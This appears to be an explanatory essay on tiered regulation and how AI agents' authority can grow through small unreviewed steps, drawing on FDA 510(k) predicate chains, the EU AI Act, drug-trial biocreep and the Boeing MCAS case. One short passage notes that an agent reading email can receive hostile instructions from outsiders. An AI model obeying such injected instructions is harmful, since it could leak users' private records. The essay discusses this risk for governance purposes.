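# Tiered AI regulation and the gradual growth of AI agents' authority

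## Risk tiers and the authority of an AI agent

Tiered regulation sorts products by risk and attaches different duties to each group. The United States has regulated medical devices this way since 1976. The European Union took the same approach to artificial intelligence in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Because low-risk products such as toothbrushes need less examination, a regulator with limited staff can spend its time on high-risk ones such as heart valves.

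A risk tier is the legal or policy category that determines how much scrutiny a system gets. It reflects the product as it was when someone classified it. Most products change a little after that, but AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, code, databases or payments, can change a great deal. Even without new software, their owners can connect them to another database, raise a spending limit or stop checking their work.

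### How a tiered regime works

In a tiered regime, the maker or the regulator classifies a product before it goes on sale. The tier determines what the maker must do, from keeping records to running clinical trials. The product stays in that tier until a condition called a trigger requires someone to review or reclassify it.

When a product changes often, it matters a great deal which changes trigger a new review of its risk tier. If every bug fix triggers one, makers have to wait for the regulator and they put off improvements, but if almost no change does, the tier ends up being based on an outdated version of the product.

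### The US device classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 generic types of medical device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. The class depends on the risk to patients and users and on the intended use, which for a scalpel is to cut tissue.

| Class | Risk | Duties | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | General controls, such as registration and reports of adverse events | About three quarters of types need no premarket submission |
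| II | Moderate | General controls, plus special controls for the device type, such as performance standards or patient registries | 510(k) clearance |
| III | High | General controls, plus premarket approval | Premarket approval (PMA) |

In a 510(k), the maker compares the new device with a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market. The FDA clears the new device if it finds the two "substantially equivalent", which broadly means that they have the same intended use and no technological difference raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. A PMA application has to contain evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government, noted in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that a 510(k) reviewer instead asks whether the device is equivalent to some other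 device "whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed".

Any type of device that was not on the market before May 1976 automatically falls into class III, whatever its risk, according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*. The maker of a new but fairly safe device can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put the device in class I or II. Once the FDA grants the request, other makers can use that device as a predicate, as the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains.

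Very few medical devices go through a PMA, the FDA's strictest route. Manufacturers listed roughly 50,000 devices with the FDA between late 2002 and late 2007. Of these, 67% were exempt from premarket review, 31% came through a 510(k) and 1% came through a PMA, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by the Institute of Medicine. Devices that use AI follow the same pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them cleared through a 510(k).

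A cleared device needs a new FDA review if it is given a new intended use or changed in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the company decides whether a change meets that description. As the Congressional Research Service explains, this arrangement assumes that a device the FDA evaluates at one point in time will stay largely the same in use. Software that learns, or that its maker updates every month, fits that assumption badly. Congress responded in 2022 by allowing predetermined change control plans, in which a maker lists future changes and test methods for the FDA to approve in advance.

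### The EU AI Act's four tiers

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by use. The European Commission currently lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026.

The next tier is high-risk systems, which include software that sorts CVs, scores exams, decides on loans or assists in robotic surgery. Before selling one, its provider (the company that places it on the market) must assess and reduce risks, use good data, log the system's activity, document how it works, inform the deployer (the organisation that uses it) and arrange for human oversight. These duties have not started. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses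 such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

The tier below that requires transparency. Chatbot users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and certain generated content must carry a label. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no rules for it. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems now in use are minimal risk.

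The tiers apply to finished systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that most agents run on. An agent built on another company's model therefore involves two sets of duties, often divided between the two companies.

Once a high-risk system is on the market, its provider monitors it, its deployer supervises its use, and both report serious incidents and malfunctions. A "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, requires a new assessment. An agent can take on more work each month without triggering an incident report, as long as it makes no visible mistake.

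### Agents and the authority they hold

The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard this as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. They describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself and adjusts its plan to the results. For example, an agent can pay a refund rather than just draft a letter promising one, as a chatbot would.

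To work out which rules apply to an agent, Nannini and colleagues look at its domain, the kinds of action it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. The agent's design is little help, since most agents share much the same one. A customer service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds falls under the transparency rules. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates and drafts rejections is high-risk, though both may run on the same model.

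Delegated authority is the set of actions a person or organisation has allowed an agent to take on their behalf. An agent starts with no authority of its own. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for an industry group that develops digital identity standards, Bucci and Lu trace every grant of authority back to a person or institution with the right to act. They also note that computers represent authority as passwords, access tokens and settings, which rarely capture the conditions the grantor intended.

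Effective authority is what an agent can do in practice before a person would stop it, regardless of its written permissions. Suppose a shop's policy allows its agent to refund up to €50 for damaged goods, but the agent's access key to the payment system works for any amount and any reason. The agent's delegated authority is €50, but its effective authority is whatever it could pay out before someone noticed. Effective authority can also be smaller than delegated authority, as when a cautious manager checks every refund that the policy lets the agent make alone.

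### The parts of an agent's authority

It is hard to say how much authority an AI agent has, but easier if authority is defined as a set of things that someone can look up or count.

| Part | What to check | Example: a shop's refunds agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Which systems and records the agent can open | Orders and customer messages |
| Changing | Which systems it can alter | Orders and the payment system |
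| Size | How much it can spend or alter, per action and in total | €50 per refund, no daily total |
| Reversibility | Which actions staff can undo, and how quickly | Staff can correct an order; they cannot unsend an email |
| Prior approval | How often a person approves an action beforehand | Every refund above €20 |
| Passing on | Whether it can give authority to other agents | Not allowed |

The list overlaps with what engineers already propose to include in each permission. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a permission name the resource, the allowed operation, limits on value, an expiry date, any approval required and whether the agent may pass the permission on. Reversibility comes from risk assessment, where IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tells organisations to judge an agent's risk by the scope of its actions, how reversible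 they are and how autonomously it works.

With no daily total, a limit of €50 per refund still lets the example agent pay out €20,000 overnight in a thousand refunds of €20, none of which needs approval. Reversibility and approval also depend on each other, since a check after the event protects people only as far as someone can still undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses similar reasoning to sort permissions into standing ones for routine, reversible, low-stakes tasks and stricter ones that vary with the risk in fields such as health care. It treats passing authority on as a separate difficulty, because an agent may do a task well and still be a poor judge of whether another agent can be trusted with it.

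### Capability and reliance

Capability is what a model could do if nothing restricted it. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. Permission for a robot to work unsupervised in a warehouse does not extend to a care home. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) mixes the two kinds of property by describing agents in terms of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Two agents could have the same generality and goal complexity but very different permissions.

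Capability and authority are harder to separate in a running system than on paper. Bucci and Lu warn that where access controls are missing or patchy, systems act up to the limit of what they can do. A more capable model can therefore gain effective authority with no change in its permissions. For example, an agent might hold a database password that grants too much access for a year without the skill to do damage with it, then be replaced by an agent that has the skill.

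Reliance is how far people act on an agent's output without checking it. It understandably grows when checks rarely find errors. Someone who has approved two hundred correct refunds may be right to spend the time on other work. But the habit of not checking can outlast the conditions that justified it. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA's framework lists this risk as automation bias, in which users over-trust systems that have worked reliably before.

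Reliance also makes advice harder to distinguish from action. Bucci and Lu hold that a system which only recommends influences decisions but exercises no authority. That rule is sound for delegated authority but understates effective authority, because a recommendation that a clerk always approves in two seconds settles the matter about as firmly as an action would.

### More authority with the same model

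In a Utah pilot, only one part of an AI system's authority increases. The company Nolla Health runs the system, which prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review a weekly sample.

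That plan does not require a different model. In every stage the system chooses from the same kind of preapproved treatment pathways and offers no oral medicines. The stages differ only in prior approval, which goes from covering all prescriptions to covering none. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If that rate held for 500 patients with one prescription each, up to 20 prescriptions that a clinician would have questioned could go out before anyone reviewed them. Some of those would reflect differences in preference between doctors, and most of the rest would do little harm because the treatments are creams for mild acne.

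Utah's officials approved these steps in advance, after outside physicians had reviewed the design, so each increase in authority has a recorded decision behind it. The state built an earlier pilot the same way. In that pilot, Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, and doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. About three months in, a licensed practitioner still authorised every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A business can remove human approval from an ordinary office agent by switching off a confirmation box.

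### When authority outgrows the tier

An agent's authority can also shrink, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that it should whenever current evidence no longer justifies it. Risk tiers are much harder to change. The FDA's classes and the AI Act's tiers are based on intended use and risk rather than directly on authority, and whoever judged the risk was judging a system with particular permissions and a particular amount of human checking.

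The shop's refunds agent enters service in the transparency tier. Over two years, the shop raises its limit to €500, gives it access to customers' payment histories, stops requiring approvals and lets it call on a second agent for difficult cases. It is still a customer service agent in the same tier, but it has far more effective authority. Then the shop lets it use those payment histories to decide which customers may pay in instalments. That looks like an assessment of creditworthiness, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, though the step may have seemed no bigger to the staff than the others.

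Authority creep is the growth of an AI agent's authority through steps that are each too small to prompt a new decision. When a system's tier is based on the authority it had on entry, authority creep raises the questions of whether later growth would trigger a reassessment and who would notice if it didn't.

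## Why a series of small changes can avoid review

For most triggers, someone compares the changed system with an earlier version, called the baseline, and decides whether the difference is large enough to need a review. If the baseline is always the previous version, a system can change a great deal over the years without ever differing much from its baseline.

A series of small changes can avoid review because "not significantly different from" is not a transitive relation. "The same height as" is transitive, so if Anna is as tall as Ben and Ben is as tall as Carla, Anna is as tall as Carla. But if each person's height is only within a centimetre of the next person's, Anna and Carla may differ by two centimetres, and the first and last people in a line of a hundred may differ by almost a metre.

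Suppose a rule exempts changes of size e or smaller from review and compares each new version only with the one before it. After n changes, the system can differ from the last reviewed version by up to n × e. It reaches that limit only if every change is as large as the rule allows and all the changes go in the same direction. If the rule instead sets the limit as a percentage, r, the changes compound, and the value can grow to as much as (1 + r)^n times its last reviewed level.

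### A refunds agent over twelve releases

A simplified version of the shop's refunds agent may pay up to €50 without a person's approval. Every month, the shop installs a new release that raises the limit by 25%. The shop's policy requires a review of any single rise above 30%.

| Release | Limit | Rise since the last release | Multiple of the first limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €50.00 | – | 1.00 |
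| 1 | €62.50 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 2 | €78.13 | 25% | 1.56 |
| 3 | €97.66 | 25% | 1.95 |
| 4 | €122.07 | 25% | 2.44 |
| 8 | €298.02 | 25% | 5.96 |
| 12 | €727.60 | 25% | 14.55 |

No release triggers a review, yet after a year the limit is 50 × 1.25^12, or about €728, more than fourteen times the amount that someone originally considered. Rises of exactly 30% would also have avoided review and taken the limit to about €1,165.

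A stricter threshold helps less than one might expect because it doesn't restrict the number of steps. Suppose the shop lowers the threshold to 5% but starts releasing updates every week. Raising the limit by 5% each week would still bring it to about €632 within a year.

With a fixed baseline, the shop compares every release with the €50 limit it first reviewed, and it holds a review once the limit has doubled. The third release, at €97.66, falls just short of that, and the fourth, at about €122, triggers a review. The reviewer may well approve the increase, but at least someone will have considered an agent that can pay €122.

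### Growth by combination

A refund limit is a single number, so its growth is easy to see once someone looks. Authority can also grow when two permissions work together. For example, an agent can email a customer's private records to a stranger only if it can both read the records and send messages.

The stranger might even ask for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an email inbox is both something the agent reads and a source of hostile instructions. Permission to read incoming email may look like the most harmless of the three, but it lets outsiders try to direct how the agent uses the other two.

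A reviewer who considers each new permission separately will miss risks that come from combining permissions. A set of n permissions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so an agent with ten permissions has 45 pairs, and an eleventh permission adds ten more. Most pairs are harmless, but someone has to find the ones that aren't. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and identified two main unsolved problems: limiting combined permissions and enforcing rules at the moment an agent acts.

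### Four ways to escape review

The moving baseline is the first of four ways an agent's authority can grow without a review. Authority can grow this way even if everyone measures honestly and follows the rule. In 510(k) clearance, the same process is called predicate creep, in which devices gradually come to differ greatly from the first devices in their predicate chain.

A change can also avoid review because the tier depends on the product's declared purpose, not its powers. The label "customer service agent" fits the shop's agent as well at €728 as it did at €50. It makes sense to consider purpose, since the same software may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, but a broad purpose leaves room for the agent's powers to grow a lot.

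The party making a change often judges how large it is, as when a US device company decides whether a modification could significantly affect safety. That party knows the product best, but it would also have to pay for a review and wait for the result, so it has a reason to find that the change is small. Outright dishonesty is probably less common than a team that looks at one modest change at a time and never considers the changes' combined effect.

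Finally, the change may happen outside the product, in a customer's settings or habits. The maker may never hear of it, and the customer may not think of switching off a confirmation box as modifying a regulated system. Sometimes only the task changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a paper on when a grant of authority should survive change, gives the example of a coding agent that goes from testing software to deploying it. The agent and its tools stay the same, but its next action has larger consequences.

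### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug trials can also have a moving baseline, and statisticians call the result biocreep. If an effective treatment for a serious disease already exists, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug passes if it is not worse by more than a set margin. A small loss of effect may be acceptable, for example in exchange for fewer side effects. But the new drug may then become the standard for testing the next one, and after several rounds an approved drug could be no better than a placebo.

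In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of eleven trials to see how often this process would happen. The first trial in each series tested a drug against a placebo, and the other ten each tested a new drug against an approved one, usually the one that seemed to work best. To pass, the new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's effect. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

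In theory, the rule allows effectiveness to decline quickly. In the first trial, patients on placebo had the disease event at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Halving that effect three times, on the trials' logarithmic scale, lowers the ratio to about 1.05. A drug with a ratio of 1.10 or less is ineffective by the study's definition.

In the simulations, an ineffective drug rarely won approval as long as each drug worked equally well from one trial to the next. It happened in 0% to 6% of the series, depending on the quality of the new drugs. Each trial had to establish with statistical confidence that the new drug was better than the margin, so a drug right at the margin usually failed. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, the effect of the standard drug also tended to rise and fall rather than decline steadily.

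The results were much worse when the patients changed. In one set of simulations, the share of patients who could benefit from this kind of drug fell from 95% to 45% over each series, as might happen if people stopped joining trials once they found a treatment that worked. Ineffective drugs then won approval in up to 16.3% of the series, and harmful ones in up to 4.9%. Even with the largest trials, ineffective drugs won approval in up to 10.2%. These errors arose because the older evidence came from patients who no longer resembled the new ones, not because the drugs had changed. Similarly, an agent's safety record may come from a time when staff still checked its work.

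The closest parallel to authority creep is a setting in which new drugs were, on average, slightly weaker than whichever drug was then the standard. In that setting, 23% of the series led to the approval of an ineffective drug, rising to 44% if the analysts ignored the uncertainty about how well the standard worked. None did when the average quality of new drugs was fixed. A release that adds 25% to the previous refund limit is similar because each increase starts from the last one. However, such a release passes every time, whereas a weaker drug still has to get through a trial.

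Poorly run trials add to the problem. If 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups look more alike. The chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can then rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. There is less evidence on how far the effectiveness of real drugs has declined. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the margins researchers choose do not prevent a loss of effect on average. It also notes that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

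The remedies that trial designers propose keep the baseline fixed. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the trials that first compared the older drug with a placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, which addresses how short a course of treatment can be, proposes testing all the candidate durations in one trial, so that a duration that has just passed never becomes the standard for a still shorter one.

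### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. When a sensor showed the wings at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Faulty sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

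As first designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of 2020, which cites Boeing's design documents. Because this fourfold increase came in a single redesign, MCAS is a better example of how a large change can escape a full review than of how a series of small ones can.

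The maximum also applied only to each activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. It did so more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight. The refunds agent with a limit of €50 per refund and no daily total has the same weakness.

Boeing did not consistently update its hazard and safety assessments as the design of MCAS changed, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). This report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also found that the certification plans did not describe the extension of MCAS to lower speeds.

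A new assessment mattered because the new limit made pilots' response time more important. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved it just over 1 degree by then. At that rate, the original limit would have stopped the movement after about two seconds, but the new limit let it continue for about nine. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic".

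The way Boeing described MCAS also reduced the scrutiny it received. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan. The House Transportation Committee accepts that the description was technically accurate, but MCAS was new to commercial aircraft.

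Boeing also did much of the judging. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft to the company. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed the system to regulators by name, had called it new, and had shown FAA staff the expanded version in test flights. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the change was not widely known within the FAA. Staff involved in flight tests knew of it, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not, Courthouse News reported. It is therefore possible that Boeing disclosed the change and that the people who most needed to assess it never did.

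Much of this was within the rules. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in certifying the MAX as a modified version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. It judged that the rules worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

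The rules also focused review on the parts that had changed and the parts affected by those changes. The sensor that measures the angle to the oncoming air was in neither group, because Boeing had carried it over from the previous model. But MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time, so a reading from an old part could now make the system push the nose down. The sensor's authority had grown through its combination with MCAS, which a list of changed parts would not have shown.

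### When small steps stay harmless

Small steps add up to less when they go in both directions. If each step has size e and is equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance from the start after n steps is about √n × e. After twelve steps that is about 3.5e, compared with 12e if they all go the same way. Changes to an agent's authority are unlikely to be so evenly split between increases and decreases. Staff ask for a higher limit when a low one gets in their way, but few people ask to lower a limit that has caused no trouble.

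Growth is also harmless when something else caps it. If the payment system blocks any refund above the original price, and the shop's most expensive product costs €90, the agent's effective authority over each order stops growing at €90, whether the written limit is €122 or €728.

There is a good case for small steps even where no such cap exists. A shop that goes from €50 to €728 over a year can compare the agent's errors after each release and go back if they increase, whereas a shop that does it in one release only discovers problems at €728. Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions works on the same principle, except that officials approved all the stages beforehand.

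The argument for small steps holds only if someone looks at the results and those results still apply at the next level. A good record on €60 refunds is decent evidence about €75 refunds but much weaker evidence about €700 refunds, which are more attractive to fraudsters.

### When a fixed baseline causes needless reviews

A fixed baseline soon becomes a nuisance. If the shop compares every release with the original €50 limit, each release from the fourth to the twelfth exceeds double that amount, and the shop has to hold nine reviews. Resetting the baseline after each completed review reduces these to three, at the fourth, eighth and twelfth releases. The limit could still reach €728, but only if three reviewers carelessly approved the increases.

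Some growth in an agent's refunds has little to do with its authority. A shop with twice as many customers will pay out about twice as much in refunds, even if its agent treats each order as before. A trigger based on the daily total would cause an unnecessary review, which a trigger based on refunds as a share of sales would avoid. Seasonal changes cause similar false alarms. If the shop raises the agent's refund limit to €120 every December and lowers it again in January, one review of the seasonal range is more useful than a new review each winter.

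Needless reviews waste time and can also make reviewers less careful. Zhang and Zhang warn that overly narrow grants of authority lead to repeated requests for confirmation, which cause consent fatigue. After many pointless requests, a reviewer may approve the next one without reading it. Drug trials involve a similar trade-off. Everson-Stewart and Emerson note that requiring new drugs to keep more of the old drug's effect would reduce biocreep but would also cause trials to reject more drugs that work.

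A fixed baseline is also only as reliable as the assessment behind it. In the simulated series in which an ineffective drug was later approved, the first trial had tended to overestimate the first drug's effect. A shop that set its original €50 limit without much thought gains little from comparing every later release with that limit.

Even with a sound fixed baseline, the shop can miss growth if it checks one number at a time. Suppose the refund limit, the number of refunds a day and the share paid without approval each rise by 90%. None has doubled, so none triggers a review. But the amount the agent could pay out in a day without approval has risen by a factor of 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9, or almost seven. To catch that, the shop has to compare the daily amount with the baseline.

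## Predicate chains in medical device clearance

In 510(k) clearance, the company that wants to sell a new device chooses the baseline, called the predicate. It may choose a device that the FDA recently cleared by comparison with a slightly older one. A series of these comparisons forms a predicate chain, which can go back decades.

Every device in a predicate chain gets a review, unlike the releases of the shop's refunds agent. Devices can still drift far from the original, because each newly cleared device can become the baseline for the next.

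### The substantial equivalence test

A company has to submit a 510(k) at least 90 days before it starts selling a device. Reviewers then work through a series of questions, which the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains with examples. In one example, a company wants to sell a knee implant with a coating that is already sold on hip implants but not on knee implants.

| Question | The knee implant with coating X |
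|---|---|
| Is there a legally marketed predicate? | Yes, a knee implant with coating A |
| Do the two have the same intended use? | Yes |
| Do they have the same technological characteristics? | No, the coatings differ chemically |
| Do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? | No. With either coating, the questions are whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how the implant is fixed in place |
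| Are the test methods acceptable? | Yes, the company shows that the methods used for coating X on hips also suit knees |
| Do the results show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate? | If they do, the FDA clears the device |

A device with the same technology as its predicate passes at the third question. The law treats technology as different only if there is a "significant change" in materials, design, energy source or other features, so a device can count as having the same technology without being identical to its predicate. According to the FDA, new devices are rarely identical to their predicates.

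Intended use is broader than the list of conditions on a device's label. One metal plate may be labelled for fractures in the middle of a long bone and another for fractures at its ends, but both have the same intended use of holding a broken long bone together. A new condition on the label creates a new intended use only if it could affect safety or effectiveness in ways that a comparison with the predicate can't adequately assess. The FDA seldom finds a new intended use, and only about 10% of its refusals to find equivalence rest on one.

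The fourth question concerns only the kind of risk. Suppose a new coating might wear out faster than the old one. The old coating could wear out too, so the kind of risk is the same and the device moves on to testing. The size of the difference matters only at the last step, when the company has to show that its device performs as well as the predicate.

A device with a new intended use, or one that raises different questions, falls into class III and needs a PMA or a De Novo request. In fiscal year 2006, the average review took 54 days for a 510(k) and 283 days for a PMA, according to *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010), a critique of device review from the consumer group Public Citizen. Companies therefore have a strong reason to look for a predicate that fits.

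Hines and colleagues also report that only 10–15% of 510(k)s contain any clinical data. Most rely on laboratory tests and comparisons of specifications, and by law the FDA may request only the information it needs to judge equivalence. Most links in a predicate chain therefore lack the patient trials that helped limit biocreep in the simulations.

### Why the chains end before 1976

When Congress created the device classes in 1976, about 1,700 types of device were already on sale. Congress let companies keep selling them while the FDA sorted the types into classes, and it allowed later devices to claim equivalence to those already on sale. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) explains that before 1976 the law dealt only with false labelling and hygiene in manufacturing, so nobody had to prove that a device was safe or that it worked.

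A predicate can be a device that was legally on sale before 28 May 1976, a device that later came through a 510(k), or one that the FDA has moved down from class III. Every 510(k) device has its own predicate, so every chain leads back to a device that never needed one. For older types of device, that is usually a product from before 1976. Newer chains can also start with a De Novo device, which the FDA assessed on its own merits through a route Congress created in 1997.

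Under the FDA's guidance, a reviewer can rely partly on the agency's earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective. For a predicate from before 1976, that finding applied to the whole type of device. Expert panels recommended a class for each type, and the FDA finalised the last of their recommendations in 1988, but this process did not involve testing each product. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg therefore argue in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) that a finding of equivalence means only that the FDA considers a device no less safe and effective than its predicate.

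An old device that surgeons have used for fifty years has a record, even if nobody ran a trial. But that record is weaker evidence about a new device, and weaker still about one ten links further along the chain.

A company may also cite a recalled device as a predicate. The law rules out a predicate only if the FDA took the device off the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so the recalled devices remain available as predicates.

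### Single, multiple and split predicates

A company needs only one predicate, and the FDA prefers one because the comparison is simpler. The agency accepts several predicates when a new device combines features of older ones with the same intended use. For example, a dialysis catheter might have a tip like one predicate's and an external section like another's. A bedside monitor can combine several measurements, each with its own predicate, as long as none interferes with the others.

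A company uses a split predicate when it cites one earlier device to show the same intended use and another, with a different intended use, to show similar technology. No single earlier device then resembles the new one in both respects. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA called this inconsistent with the legal standard. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) noted that the FDA had already taken this position in practice for several years but had not made it official policy.

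The FDA doesn't let the company cite the hip implant as a predicate for coating X on its knee implant. But once the knee implant has passed the first four questions by comparison with another knee implant, the company can use the hip implant as a "reference device" to justify its methods for testing the coating.

### From a drug test to a tumour test

Hines and colleagues describe a chain in which a device changed almost completely in two steps. In 1995, the FDA cleared the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, which tested for illegal drugs. In 2005, it cleared BioPlex 2200 software as equivalent to the Remedi system. The software helped to diagnose autoimmune disorders by comparing a patient's antibody results with a database. In 2008, the FDA cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test as equivalent to the BioPlex software. The Pathwork test compares gene activity in a tumour with that of 15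 common tumours to suggest where in the body the cancer began.

All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but the consequences of an error are very different. Someone with a false positive drug test can ask for another, whereas a cancer patient might receive the wrong treatment. A broad description of a device's function hides this difference, much as the label "customer service agent" did for the shop's agent.

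The FDA has also rejected some distant comparisons. One company proposed electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure, as the predicate for a device that treats depression with a magnetic field. The FDA agreed to review the claim as a 510(k) but found that the two devices were not equivalent. The magnetic device later reached the market through a De Novo request.

Pressure from a company can change whether the FDA clears a device. ReGen's Menaflex, a collagen implant for damaged knee cartilage, had failed to show a benefit on any of the three main clinical measures in a two-year randomised trial. ReGen then submitted it as a surgical mesh. The FDA rejected the first two of these 510(k) submissions and cleared the third in 2008, although none of the meshes cited as predicates were used in a weight-bearing joint. A year later, the FDA published a report criticising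 its own handling of the review, including the unusual involvement of senior officials.

Hines and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and could not estimate how common such problems were. The cases show that the test permits large drift, but not that large drift is the usual result.

### The ASR XL hip implant

Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of the DePuy ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup, through 95 different devices over more than five decades. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008, even though it was a class III type, because the agency had not yet required premarket approval for that type.

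*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) summarises the case of DePuy's ASR XL implant, which combined three features from earlier devices through split predicates. The combination had not gone through a clinical trial. The implant shed metal particles, and DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010 after joint registries in Australia and the UK reported that unusually many patients needed early repeat surgery.

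DePuy also sold an ASR implant for hip resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. The FDA treated resurfacing as new and required a PMA, for which DePuy had to run a clinical study. The implant went on sale in Europe, but the stricter route kept it out of the US market. The other ASR implant entered that market through a chain of equivalence claims.

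It is harder to say how much of the harm the chain caused. The ASR XL was also sold in Europe, which did not use the 510(k), and failed there too. Its 95 ancestors do not by themselves show that anything went wrong, since plenty of successful devices probably have just as many. The lack of a clinical study of the new combination is a more convincing explanation than the length of the chain.

### The ancestors of 77 surgical meshes

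Surgeons use surgical mesh to repair hernias and support weakened tissue. Zargar and Carr studied all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, which avoided the problem of picking a device because it had failed. They looked up each mesh's predicates, then the predicates of those predicates, and continued as far as public records allowed.

Of the 77 meshes, 74 had public information about their predicates. A typical mesh cited just one predicate, but the median full ancestry contained 33 devices, and the largest contained 165. Ancestries spanned an average of seven generations. Many devices appeared in several ancestries, so the network contained 400 different ancestors.

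The paper's two figures for descent from devices sold before 1976, 97% and 70%, describe different groups. The 70% refers to the 74 recent meshes, 52 of which Zargar and Carr could trace back to a mesh from before 1976. The other 22 chains each ended at a device with no public information about its predicates, though Zargar and Carr believe that these would also have led to a mesh from before 1976.

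The 97% refers to descent from six meshes that date from before 1976. The paper gives them 387 descendants in total, and the figure probably comes from dividing 387 by 400. It may be too high, because the paper adds the 183 descendants of one old mesh, Mersilene, to the 120 of another, Prolene, to get 303, which would count any mesh descended from both twice. The 70% is the safer figure for how many new meshes have a documented link to an untested device.

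Only one recent mesh directly cited a device from before 1976. On average, the immediate predicates had been cleared about 4.5 years before the new mesh. As in the refunds example, the baseline moves, with a new starting point every few years.

Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each. Zargar and Carr searched the FDA's public records and found no clinical data for any of them. The summaries for three mentioned laboratory testing but gave no detailed results. The FDA may have seen more than it published, since the summaries leave out much of what companies submit.

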